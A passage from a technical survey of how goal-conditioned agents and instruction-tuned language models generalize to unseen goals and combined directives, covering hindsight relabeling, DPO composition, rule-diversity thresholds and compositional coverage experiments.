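Larger networks helped in the study by Bortkiewicz and colleagues, who trained value estimates on fresh experience, but not in the one by Ghugare and colleagues, who trained imitators on fixed data. The studies also differ in other ways, and neither is enough to conclude that scale will or won't solve the problem for language models.

### Why combined directives are harder to stitch

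In a maze, stitching joins parts of two routes where they cross. Two answers can't reach the same state again after they differ by a word, because the state includes everything written so far. Stitching answers therefore depends on recognizing when two different texts are similar in the relevant way, and there is no agreed measure of that similarity.

Some combined directives also have parts that must hold at the same time. "Be brief and write for a child" is one example, because a brief technical paragraph followed by a long one for children satisfies neither part. Other combined directives, such as "Begin with a summary and end with a question," can be followed one part at a time. The same is true of one task in the study by Ghugare and colleagues. The agent collects one key in some training episodes and a second key in others, and the test requires both, which the agent can collect one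 after the other.

Reinforcement learning with a reward model offers a different way to combine directives, because it can score answers that nobody has written yet. Suppose the reward model's score for "A and B" is the sum of its scores for A and for B. The closed form that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO then gives the best policy for the combination in terms of the policies for its parts:

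$$\pi_{A\text{ and }B}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_A(y \mid x)\,\pi_B(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose 20% of the reference model's answers are brief and 20% are written for children, independently, so that 4% are both. If training on either directive alone raises the share of answers that follow it to 69%, the formula gives a policy in which 48% of answers follow both, even if no training comparison combines the two directives.

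These predictions assume that the score for a combined instruction is the sum of the scores for its parts, but training on separate instructions doesn't guarantee this. The reward model might treat "A and B" as mostly A, or as something unfamiliar. Adding scores is also not always right, because it lets an answer make up for ignoring one part by doing extremely well on the other. For example, a one-line answer full of jargon could score well on a request for a short explanation for a child, but the user would not be happy with it.

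## Experiments with agents given new goals and relabeled instructions

The bound on performance with new goals is the same for an agent that has learned to subtract its position from the goal as for one that has memorized its routes, so distinguishing them requires testing both on new goals. Yang and colleagues ran this test with several learning methods, first on a two-dimensional plane and then with simulated robots.

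### Goals on the other half of the circle

On the plane, the agent moves at most one unit along each axis per step, and most of its training goals lie on the upper half of a circle of radius 10. The test goals lie all around that circle and a second one of radius 20. Every agent learned offline, from recorded episodes alone. The table gives success rates in percent for agents that learned from 10 clean expert episodes or from 50 noisy ones.

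| Method | 10 expert episodes, radius 10 | 10 expert episodes, radius 20 | 50 noisy episodes, radius 10 | 50 noisy episodes, radius 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 67 | 45 | 57 | 10 |
| Imitation of relabeled episodes | 72 | 3 | 98 | 33 |
| Weighted imitation of relabeled episodes | 82 | 40 | 96 | 81 |
| Value learning with relabeling | 0 | 0 | 60 | 16 |
| Conservative Q-learning with relabeling | 39 | 1 | 84 | 75 |
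| GOAT | 86 | 48 | 100 | 92 |

Plain imitation copies every recorded move, so it does fairly well with clean data but copies the noise in noisy data. Weighted imitation gives more weight to moves that turned out well. GOAT, which Yang and colleagues built on their bound, is a refined version of weighted imitation.

The larger circle is the harder test. Half of the smaller circle was used for training, so an agent that can only travel upward could still reach about 50% of the goals there.

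### Why pessimism can hold an agent to its training goals

A value learner estimates how good each action is and picks the one with the highest estimate. Offline, it can't try actions to check its estimates, so if it overrates an action that never occurs in the data, it will choose that action and the error will go uncorrected. Yang and colleagues attribute the zeros in the table to this problem.

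Conservative Q-learning corrects value estimates pessimistically. During training, it lowers the estimates for actions that look attractive and raises those for recorded actions, so an action needs support in the data to be chosen.

Suppose the agent is at the centre of the circle, and all the recorded moves from there go up. For a goal straight below, the right move is down, with a true value of 0.8. The data has no downward moves from the centre, so the penalty might lower the estimate of that value to 0.2. If the estimate for moving up is 0.4, the agent moves up, away from its goal. For goals on the upper half, the same penalty does little harm because the right moves are in the data. With the clean expert episodes, the conservative agent's paths stayed in the upper half.

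A weighted imitator learns a function from position and goal to a move. It never scores moves that are missing from the training data, and its loss does not penalize moving down. When the goal is in the lower half, the function still outputs a move, which is correct if the function is close to subtracting the position from the goal.

The conservative agent still beat the ordinary value learner in every column, and with 50 noisy episodes it reached 75% of the goals on the larger circle. It did much worse with the expert episodes, which covered a narrow range of behavior. Yang and colleagues varied the strength of the pessimism penalty 500-fold on these episodes, and success on the larger circle never rose above 9%.

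### Seventeen robot tasks outside the training data

The robot experiments use a simulated hand and a simulated arm that reaches, pushes, lifts and slides. Each of nine groups has one familiar task and at least one unseen task, with 17 unseen tasks in all. In one group, the training episodes keep both the box and its target on the right side of a table, and the unseen tasks move one or both to the left.

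Plain imitation succeeded in 59.5% of attempts at the familiar tasks and 21.7% at the unseen ones. Conservative Q-learning with relabeling scored 68.7% and 46.5%, and GOAT scored 90.3% and 67.9%. Four of the 17 unseen tasks change only the object's starting position and keep its target in the familiar region. Excluding those four lowers the unseen averages to 16.6%, 46.3% and 65.8% but doesn't change the ranking.

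Yang and colleagues also built GOAT up from plain imitation, one component at a time.

| Component added | What it does | Success on unseen tasks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain imitation) | Copies every recorded move | 21.7% | |
| Hindsight relabeling | Adds goals that the episodes actually reached | 28.8% | 7.1 |
| Advantage weighting | Favors moves that did better than the policy's usual move | 53.1% | 24.3 |
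| Data selection | Nearly ignores the moves with the lowest advantage | 62.1% | 9.0 |
| Five value networks | Averages several estimates of the advantage | 63.4% | 1.3 |
| Uncertainty weighting | Favors state-goal pairs on which the five networks disagree | 67.9% | 4.5 |
| Lopsided value loss | Penalizes overestimates more than underestimates | 70.9% | 3.0 |

The basic form of GOAT is complete at the sixth row. The two components that separate good actions from bad account for most of the improvement, though the gains would probably differ if the components were added in another order. Relabeling without this separation adds only 7 points. Uncertainty weighting puts into practice the advice to balance the training set, because the networks tend to disagree where data are scarce. The last component is mildly pessimistic but does no harm on average, presumably because the agent still learns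 its actions by imitation and uses the values only as weights.

Testing only on familiar tasks would have hidden some of these differences. In one variant, Yang and colleagues replaced the networks that estimate the value of actions with networks that estimate only the value of states. Success on familiar tasks fell only from 90.3% to 87.8%, but on unseen tasks it fell from 67.9% to 51.4%.

All of the new goals differ from the training goals only in position, which falls outside the range used in training. Even so, GOAT's success rate at sliding an object fell from 76.9% for nearby targets to 29.0% for distant ones. No test required the arm to produce a different kind of result, such as leaving the box upside down.

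### Jang's proposal to "just ask"

Coordinates can only express goals about position, while language can also describe how, or how well, an agent acts. In *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021), Eric Jang proposed using such descriptions to train agents. He argued that supervised learning easily absorbs large, varied datasets, whereas reinforcement learning needs a great many episodes to get a reliable direction for each update. He therefore suggested collecting all sorts of behaviour, good and bad, describing each episode in words afterwards, and training a model to predict the behaviour from the description. The user can then ask the model for the behaviour they want.

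The proposal depends on generalization to unseen goals. To get a model that can do a task $g^\star$, Jang recommends training it on many related tasks $g \neq g^\star$ and giving it $g^\star$ only at test time. He applies the same method to alignment by running the model, labeling each output with the standard it actually met, training on all the outputs, and then asking for the desired standard. For example, if the labels include "polite but evasive" and "rude but accurate", a user could ask for "polite and accurate" even if no output in the data had that label.

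Jang relied on other people's results rather than running experiments. One came from the Decision Transformer, which learns from episodes labeled with their total reward and is then asked for a high reward. Another came from an image generator that drew a banana performing stand-up comedy, a picture he assumed was not in its training data. He described ideas of this sort as "borderline-naive" but worth taking seriously, because large models seemed to generalize better as they grew.

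His example closest to preference training is D-REX, a method for learning a reward from an imperfect agent. It adds varying amounts of noise to the agent's actions, assumes that noisier episodes are worse, and trains a model to rank pairs of episodes. The ranking model could then identify episodes that were better than any in its training set. The main recipe imitates whatever fits the label without comparing episodes, which leaves it open to hindsight bias when outcomes depend on luck.

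### Hindsight Instruction Relabeling

Two years later, Zhang and colleagues tried relabeling on a language model. Their method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), alternates between two phases:

1. **Sampling.** The model answers training questions under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". The sampling is fairly random, so the answers vary.
2. **Relabeling and training.** A program compares each answer with the known solution. If the answer is wrong, its instruction becomes "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". The model then trains on all the answers with their corrected instructions.

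Relabeling makes every answer, including the failures, a good example of some instruction. An earlier method, Final-Answer RL, keeps only the correct answers.

HIR also has a contrastive loss, which is meant to stop the model from giving the same output under different instructions. Let $P(o_i \mid q_k, p_k)$ be the probability of answer $o_i$ given question $q_k$ and instruction $p_k$. The loss is

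$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = -\sum_i \log \frac{P(o_i \mid q_i, p_i)}{\sum_k P(o_i \mid q_k, p_k)}.$$

When the same question appears under both instructions, an answer with a probability of 0.6 under its own instruction and 0.2 under the other has a loss of $-\log(0.6/0.8) \approx 0.29$. If the model ignores the instruction, the two probabilities are equal and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, as for a contrast pair. But the formula also compares each answer across different questions, so the model can reduce much of the loss by attending to the question alone. Zhang and colleagues tested the method with several of its other parts removed, but they did not test removing this one.

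"The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers" trained a separate copy of FLAN-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model from Google, on each of 12 BigBench reasoning tasks, such as working out dates, counting objects and tracking items that people swap. Each copy trained on 80% of a task's questions and was tested on the other 20%. Average accuracy over the 12 tasks was 27% before training, 35% after standard reinforcement learning, 56% after Final-Answer RL and 68% after Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR). Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers reached 64%. The largest gains were on tracking swapped objects. With five objects, HIR scored 61.2%, while both reinforcement learning baselines stayed at 15.6%.

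These are good results for learning from failure, but they test new questions rather than new instructions. The appendix gives only the two instructions quoted above, and no reported test used any others. The scores also measure only correct answers, so they don't show whether the trained model would give a wrong answer on request. A model trained on two opposite instructions could learn to tell them apart without learning anything that would help it follow a third.

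Zhang and colleagues mentioned a richer scheme, in which a reward model scores each answer and the label becomes "give me an answer that ranks about 75% in training data". Training on some percentages and evaluating on others would properly test generalization to new values. They chose the simpler scheme because human feedback is hard to collect.

### Language models as relabelers

A program can mark an answer wrong, but it can't easily describe what an agent did instead of its task, so more recent work uses a language model to write that description.

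*Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* applies the idea to Craftax, a survival game with 22 built-in achievements such as collecting wood and defeating a zombie. An 8-billion-parameter language model reads a text log of each episode and proposes instructions that the agent might have been following. The agent gets no reward from the game, but it learned to complete about 10 of the achievements at least sometimes. The baselines, one of which received the game's true reward, learned fewer than four.

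The new instructions in this test are rewordings, three simple and three more elaborate for each achievement. For example, "collect wood" becomes "pick up logs from the ground". The relabeled agent scored higher than the baselines on all of them. The baselines' scores hardly changed with the wording, which the researchers attribute to these agents repeating a few simple actions whatever the instruction was. A steady score across rewordings is therefore good evidence of robustness only if the agent also behaves differently when the meaning changes.

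*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels failed episodes from language-model agents that use websites and software tools. Suppose an agent has to find a supplier below a certain price, compares seven, and picks one slightly above the limit. It has failed, but the episode is a good example of comparing suppliers. A model summarizes what the agent achieved and writes a request that the episode would satisfy. The request and the episode together become a training example.

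The main test uses WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites. Ding collected 3,000 failures and 500 successes on 612 of the tasks and kept the other 200 for testing. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the results on the test tasks were:

| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original goals | 13.9% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| Random goals in place of the relabeled ones | 20.4% |
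| Full method | 26.5% |

Training with random goals still worked better than training on successes alone, so part of the gain from 17.8% to 26.5% may come from extra practice at operating websites, regardless of the labels. The remaining 6 points are better evidence that accurate labels matter.

The 200 test tasks come from the same websites and categories as the training tasks, so they mostly involve new values and new combinations. Ding also tested models trained on the web tasks on ToolBench, a benchmark of calls to software interfaces, which is closer to a new kind of task. They scored 9.5 points higher than models trained only on successful web episodes. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, which may fail in ways that are harder to relabel. The study's results hint at this, since the share of failures that the method could relabel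 fell from 71.5% to 66.0% when the trained model generated its own failures for two further rounds. Success rose only to 28.2%.

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) relabels a robot's failed attempts with new instructions during training. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. The baseline, GRPO, has the robot attempt an instruction several times and reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average, so there is nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. Xu and colleagues show a video of one failed attempt to a vision-language model, which writes an instruction describing what the robot did. The same model then scores the whole group of attempts against that new instruction.

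On simulated tasks, relabeling matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts. A physical robot arm that had learned nine tasks from demonstrations initially had no success at a new one, "put the green container in the bowl". After 160 attempts, it succeeded 56% of the time with relabeling and 22% without it.

The new tasks keep the scenes and objects of the demonstrations but change which object to move or where it should go. They are new only relative to the demonstrations, because the robot went on to practise them. The results therefore show faster learning on a new instruction rather than success on the first attempt. Xu and colleagues report one small test without such practice, in which robots trained on one set of tasks received eight instructions from another set, with new scenes. The relabeled version did better on five, worse on one and equally well on two.

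An adapted version of HIR, which imitates each relabeled episode, reached 1.5% at a stage when GRPO had reached 22.8% and the paper's own method 29.1%. Imitating relabeled data seems to require a way to tell good actions from bad, as it did for GOAT.

### Catching wrong labels

A language model asked what a robot accomplished will usually name an accomplishment, even if the robot only bumped into the table. Training on such a label teaches the wrong meaning of the instruction. Xu and colleagues measured how much it matters that instructions match attempts by shuffling the new instructions among groups of attempts and leaving everything else unchanged. Success at closing a microwave door fell from 94% to 0%.

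Their safeguards mostly allow the labeling model to abstain. The model receives a list of the objects in the scene and can answer "Nothing" if the robot touched none of them. When it scores the attempts, it can answer "unsure", which counts as half a success. Removing the object list or either form of abstention reduced the gains. But because the same model writes and checks the labels, it may repeat its own mistakes.

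Ding uses a second model for this reason. GPT-4o-mini writes the new goal, Qwen2.5-72B checks it against the episode, and both must be confident that the episode achieves it. Three annotators judged samples of the accepted labels from WebArena. They found 94.1% valid when GPT-4o-mini worked alone, 95.6% when one model did both jobs at different settings, and 97.1% with two different models. Cleaner labels went with better agents:

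| Check on the labels | Invalid labels | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence filter | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| One model | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| Two different models | 2.9% | 26.5% |

The filter also discards many valid labels, since the annotators judged 38.7% of the rejected labels to be valid. If no label passes both models, the published algorithm can accept one that the second model has not checked, provided that the first model's confidence is within 20% of the threshold.

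Other methods use similarity scores instead of a judge. The Craftax agent counts an instruction as achieved when a numerical representation of what just happened is close enough to that of the instruction. A low threshold speeds up early learning but rewards half-finished tasks, while a high one gives fewer but clearer rewards. The researchers also mix in instructions written by fixed rules, because the language model sometimes misreads long logs. In *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026), a model describes the whole route that a navigating agent took. The method weights each training example by how well the images along the route match the description, especially the landmarks it names, so doubtful descriptions count for less but aren't rejected outright.

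All of these checks test whether the label accurately describes the episode, but an accurately labeled episode can still be a poor training example. If an agent opens the settings page after ten minutes of random clicking, the label "Visit the settings page" is accurate, but an agent trained to imitate the episode would also learn to click at random. Ding partly addresses this problem by discarding episodes with serious reasoning errors and giving less weight to those with smaller ones. Without that step, success fell by 1.5 points.

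### From agents to preference-trained language models

Nearly all the goals in these experiments are tasks, such as moving a box or finding a supplier. Only HIR varies something like a directive, using two instructions. The experiments are therefore indirect evidence about novel directives, although the simulated ones have an exact test of success.

The learning methods also differ, since most of these agents learn by imitation or by maximizing a reward, while preference training compares two answers. Ding's method is a partial exception because it includes a DPO stage. An ordinary DPO pair has one prompt and two answers, but Ding's pairs have one episode $\tau$ and two goals, with the relabeled goal $\hat g$ in the preferred version and the original goal $g$ in the rejected one. As with contrast pairs, a model can lower its loss on these pairs only by using the goal. Removing the DPO stage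 cut success from 26.5% to 24.0%.

These pairs don't quite fit the theory behind DPO. Solving for the reward in DPO's closed form gives

$$r(g,\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(\tau \mid g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid g)} + \beta \log Z(g),$$

where $Z(g)$ depends only on the prompt and so cancels in an ordinary pair. With two goals, the difference $\beta \log Z(\hat g) - \beta \log Z(g)$ remains, and the usual DPO loss has no term for it. The method may work well anyway, but it no longer fits the preference model exactly.

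Conservative Q-learning also has a loose counterpart in preference training, the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Both discourage behaviour that earlier data don't support, but their effects on a novel directive could be quite different. The conservative agent on the plane had never moved down, whereas a reference model has usually been trained on many short answers and many instructions to be brief. The penalty might even preserve the model's ability to follow a directive that the preference data left out. The agent experiments can't show whether it does, because agents such as GOAT start with no knowledge of language.

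Relabeling is also harder with long answers. When a model trains on text it wrote under another instruction, an exact correction multiplies together one probability ratio per step. In the robot data, the median product was about $2 \times 10^{-12}$, so Xu and colleagues corrected each step separately and accepted some bias. Similarly, if each token of a 200-token answer is 10% less likely under the new instruction, the product is $0.9^{200} \approx 7 \times 10^{-10}$, and the answer would have almost no effect on training.

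Relabeling comparisons instead of single episodes would bring the two lines of work closer together. If a long answer beat a short one under "be thorough", a developer could reverse the preference and label it "be brief", creating a contrast pair without any new text. None of these agent studies trains a model on relabeled comparisons and then tests it on an instruction it has never seen.

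## Experiments with small models on the number and combination of directives

A large language model may have learned a test directive during earlier training, even if the directive is absent from the preference data. Researchers can be certain that a test instruction is unseen only if they start from a network with random weights and generate all of its training data themselves. Such experiments are less realistic, because the models are tiny, their instructions are artificial, and most of them learn from correct answers rather than from comparisons.

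### How many rules a model needs

In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small six-layer transformers to apply rewriting rules to strings of letters. For example, the rule "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi", because only the first match changes. The rule corresponds to the directive and the string to the task. In the experiments, the patterns were 20 letters long, so about $2 \times 10^{28}$ were possible. Each test used 100,000 examples, all with rules absent from training.

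Every model was trained on a million examples, so more rules meant fewer examples of each. Generalization to new rules appeared abruptly at around 400 training rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalized, despite having more than 3,000 examples per rule, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule.

A plausible explanation is that a model trained on 200 rules can fit its data by learning 200 separate habits. More examples of the same rules would make those habits more reliable, but training would still not favor replacing them. With thousands of rules, one general procedure for finding and replacing letters is probably easier to learn than a separate habit for each rule.

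Zhang and colleagues then added examples in which the pattern didn't occur in the string, so the correct answer was an unchanged copy. Models trained on few rules copied every string, so they were right only when the rule didn't apply. If half the test rules had been inapplicable, such a model would have scored 50% without following any rules.

Real datasets also have many examples of common instructions and few of rare ones. Once the examples were spread too unevenly, accuracy on new rules fell steeply for models trained on 1,000 rules, but only slightly for those trained on 10,000 or more. In a fuller version of the study, *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), Zhang and colleagues explain that more than half the rules in a skewed set of 1,000 can be so rare that the model is in effect training on fewer than 500. Balancing the training set, as theory advises, therefore matters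 most when the number of distinct directives is barely sufficient.

Training on a large number of similar rules was not enough for models to generalize. Models trained only on patterns with heavily repeated letters, such as "aaabbbccc", scored zero on less repetitive patterns. Adding a second restricted type, in which a whole block of letters repeats, did not help. When mirrored patterns were added as a third type, models trained on 5,000 rules reached high accuracy on unrestricted rules, but models trained on 500 still scored zero. A preference dataset with thousands of directives that all concern length may be narrow in the same way.

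Models also did better when their training tasks were more varied. In one test, the pattern occurred between 1 and 20 times in each string. Models trained on 500 rules got at most 7% right if the pattern had always occurred the same number of times in training, and 62% if that number had varied.

### Why the threshold does not apply to pretrained models

These results don't mean that a preference dataset needs 400 directives. The threshold changed within these experiments depending on how varied the rules and strings were. Every rule also called for the same operation with different letters, so a new rule is most like a new value for a familiar directive, such as a different word limit. The experiments don't show how many kinds of directive a model must be trained on before it can follow a new kind.

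A pretrained model can usually replace letters on request before any fine-tuning, so its later success with a new rule may not be a result of the fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 a harder task. It had to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the replacement by shifting each letter a stated number of places in the alphabet. After training on few instructions, the model solved only the cases that required no change. Training on more instructions improved its results.

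So the benefit of diversity extends to at least one pretrained model, but the number of instructions needed depends on what the model has already learned. That number could be close to zero for a directive like "be brief".

### Combinations that are new only in form

The rewriting rules were given one at a time, whereas Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, gave models several known functions to apply in an order they had not seen. The input was a list of function names and a string of letters. A direct model wrote only the final result, while a step-by-step model wrote the result of each function in turn.

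In their first dataset, each of six functions uses a random table to swap every letter for another. The functions can be applied in 720 orders, and the models trained on 576 of them. The direct model learned those 576 almost perfectly, including on new strings, but scored 0% on the other 144 orders and on sequences of only two functions. A test that held out strings but not orders would have missed this failure. The step-by-step model was nearly perfect on the unseen orders.

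Pruthi and colleagues then added a function that does nothing, and the direct model's accuracy on unseen sequences rose from zero to nearly perfect. They call two different sequences of functions compositionally equivalent if they always give the same result, as "A, nothing, B" and "A, B, nothing" do. A model that has learned one of these sequences as a single block can reuse that block for the other without learning to combine functions.

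Their second dataset uses ordinary operations, such as sorting letters, keeping only the vowels and returning the most frequent letter. Equivalences arise naturally here. Keeping the vowels of "banana" and then taking the most frequent letter gives "a", and so does the reverse order. The researchers varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training:

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
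|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the direct model | 0.4% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 44.9% | 78.2% |

They counted two sequences as equivalent if the results matched on as little as 1% of strings. When they required a 95% match instead, accuracy was 84% on a split that supposedly had no shared equivalents, because the split still contained many sequences that matched on fewer strings. Under the 1% standard, accuracy was 4%.

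The pattern also appeared in larger pretrained models. Fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters, improved as the share of equivalents rose. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, had to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with several solutions to each problem. Training on some of the solutions to a problem substantially raised accuracy on the others. Without those solutions in the training data, fine-tuning barely improved accuracy. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this result. Real programs differ in many ways, and Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence was the only cause.

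A new combination of directives can also be equivalent to a directive used in training. "Be brief and use at most 50 words" calls for roughly the same answers as "use at most 50 words", so a model trained on the second will appear to generalize to the first. Testers can check for this by generating answers under the training directives and scoring them under the new combination. If many of those answers pass, the combination differs from the training directives only in wording.

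### Direct answers and written steps

Zhang and colleagues' models generalized from 1,000 rules, while Pruthi's direct models did not generalize from 576 sequences. The difference is probably due to the input. A rewriting rule contains the letters to find and the letters to insert, so one procedure can handle any rule. A function name is only a label, so the model must recall what each label means and chain the functions together before it writes anything. Directives lie somewhere in between. "Use at most 15 words" includes the criterion for following it, but to follow "be thorough", the model must rely on what it has learned about the phrase.

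A language model that answers immediately resembles the direct model. If it reasons first, it can draft an answer and then shorten it. If the results also hold for language models, reasoning should help most with directives that the model can satisfy one after another.

Written steps only partly solve the problem, though. When Pruthi and colleagues tested the step-by-step models on a different number of functions than in training, the models did well only near the training length. On the second dataset, the models also sometimes reached the right result through wrong intermediate steps.

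In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that written steps can mislead a model that sees all its earlier work, because it may learn to copy a value that happened to match the answer in training instead of solving the current step. Their ordinary step-by-step model failed on problems only modestly longer than those in training. A version that solved each subproblem in a separate context, without the surrounding text, remained accurate on much longer problems.

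### Measuring coverage

Both types of model also did worse when familiar functions turned up in unfamiliar places. Pruthi and colleagues measure this in two ways. The position-wise measure compares how often each function $f$ occupies each position $j$ in training and in testing:

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{f} P_{\text{test}}(T_j = f)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{test}}(T_j = f)}{P_{\text{train}}(T_j = f)},$$

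where $k$ is the number of positions and $T_j$ is the function in position $j$. The measure is zero if the frequencies are the same. Suppose "sort" comes first in 90% of training sequences and 10% of test sequences, with "shift" first in the rest. That position contributes $0.8 \log 9 \approx 1.76$ to the sum. If a function appears in the test in a position it never held in training, the measure is infinite. The pair-wise measure applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring functions.

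The theoretical bound on unseen goals is the same for all of these splits, but the coverage measures depend on the contents of the sequences, so they can distinguish a mild departure from a severe one.

Accuracy fell steadily as the position-wise measure rose. Changing how often pairs appeared had a similar effect with the ordinary operations, but with the random tables it made little difference until some pairs were missing from training altogether.

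Skewing the frequencies also reduced the number of distinct sequences, in one case from 360 to 50, which caused part of the decline. To correct for this, Pruthi and colleagues trained comparison models on equally few sequences without the skew. For the ordinary operations, the effect of position was then smaller but still significant.

### Choosing 25 directives out of 125

The same measures can help a developer choose training directives. Suppose each directive specifies a length, an audience and a tone, with five options for each. This gives $5 \times 5 \times 5 = 125$ possible directives, but the developer can collect comparisons for only 25.

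One choice is to number the options from 0 to 4, take all 25 combinations of length and audience, and set the tone to the remainder when length plus audience is divided by 5. For example, length 3 and audience 4 add up to 7, so that directive gets tone 2. Each directive contains three pairs of options (length with audience, length with tone, and audience with tone), and the 25 directives together contain each of the 75 possible pairs exactly once.

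The other choice is to use the same combinations of length and audience but ask for a formal tone every time.

| | Balanced set | Formal tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Options seen in training | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Pairs seen in training | 75 of 75 | 35 of 75 |
| Unseen directives made up entirely of familiar pairs | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Position-wise measure, with one position per attribute | 0 | infinite |

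*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an outer limit for compositional generalization as everything that can be assembled from the options seen in training. For the balanced set, this covers all 125 directives. For the formal set, it covers only the $5 \times 5 \times 1 = 25$ training directives. A model may still fail on directives within the limit. Five directives that share no options also have a limit of 125, but they contain only 15 of the 75 pairs of options. The paper's theorem on correct recombination also requires, among other conditions, that training covers how neighbouring parts fit together.

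For the balanced set, the coverage results predict no loss from unfamiliar options or pairs. A model trained from scratch could still fail, because 25 directives are few enough to memorize and the direct models in Pruthi's first dataset failed despite uniform coverage. A pretrained model is more likely to succeed because it has already learned what the options mean.

Training on the formal set should give much worse results. All 100 unseen directives ask for a tone that never appeared in training, so a model trained from scratch has no way to learn what "playful" means. A pretrained model has already learned the word, but its preference training has favored formal answers throughout. The most likely failure is a well-written formal answer of the right length for the right audience. Tests that kept the tone formal would not reveal this failure.

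*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) contains a milder version of this comparison. A model first learned many computer commands one at a time, then trained on pipelines, in which each command passes its output to the next. This training improved its pipelines considerably, but less when they used any of the 30 commands that had appeared only on their own.

Covering every pair of options still takes few directives as attributes are added. Six attributes with five options each allow 15,625 possible directives, but an orthogonal array, a standard design from statistics, again covers all pairs with 25. It doesn't cover every combination of three options, so it would miss cases in which three requirements affect one another.

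### Reinforcement learning on combined skills

Covering every pair still requires training data for combinations. A model that has mastered each part might be able to combine the parts without further training, and one training method might make this easier than another. Researchers have tested both ideas since 2025, mostly with pretrained models and invented skills.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model 25 string functions with meaningless names such as "func_16". The functions did things like remove repeated neighbouring letters or reverse the order of words. The model saw the definitions only while generating its first training answers, and the researchers then deleted the definitions from the training prompts. In a second stage, the model practised on one group of functions. The test used the other group, so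 the model had to combine functions it had learned only individually.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Imitation of correct answers on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy with four functions from 1% to 15%. On three-function problems, the other models ignored part of the combination in more than half of their answers. After reinforcement learning on pairs, this error disappeared, and most of the remaining mistakes were in carrying out a single function.

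The skill of combining carried over to Countdown, a task in which a model must reach a target number by arithmetic on a given set of numbers. A model that knew the basic arithmetic skills solved 17% of three-number problems before reinforcement learning on combined string functions and 35% after. A model without the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

Other studies also find that training on single skills does not reliably teach models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills raised accuracy on those skills, often to above 69%, but models generally failed on problems that required two of them together. Yuan and colleagues attribute such results to training that never rewards combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved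 the individual skills, but training on individual skills did not reliably improve performance on combined tasks. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked mathematics problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

The form of the combination also matters. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) analysed Countdown solutions as trees of smaller calculations. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalized to larger problems and to tree shapes absent from training. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained weak on trees with most of the calculations on the right-hand side.

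### What failed attempts add

Imitation and reinforcement learning in Yuan's experiment used the same type of problem, so the difference must come from how each method uses the model's attempts. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) studied this in a model trained from scratch. The model first learned individual rewriting steps, then had to reduce a long string to a single letter in limited space. The harder problems were too long to solve one step at a time, so the model had to merge several steps into one.

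Before the second stage, the model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Training the model to imitate correct attempts improved results faster at first, but progress then stalled. Both methods produced merged steps, but far more of those from imitation broke the rules of the task.

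The reward depended only on the final letter, so a correct attempt could contain an invalid step. Imitation copies the whole attempt, invalid step included. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, also uses the failed attempts. Suppose $n$ out of $G$ attempts at a problem succeed, and a certain step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving out some technical terms, GRPO changes the step's probability in proportion to

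$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and an invalid step appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures, the step's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is $0.50 - 0.75 = -0.25$, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Imitation trains the model only on the 4 successes, including the 2 that contain the invalid step, as examples of correct work.

Like GRPO, preference training with DPO lowers the probability of answers judged worse. This suggests that comparisons could teach combinations of directives better than good examples alone, but none of these experiments tested DPO.

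### Whether the model must already combine skills

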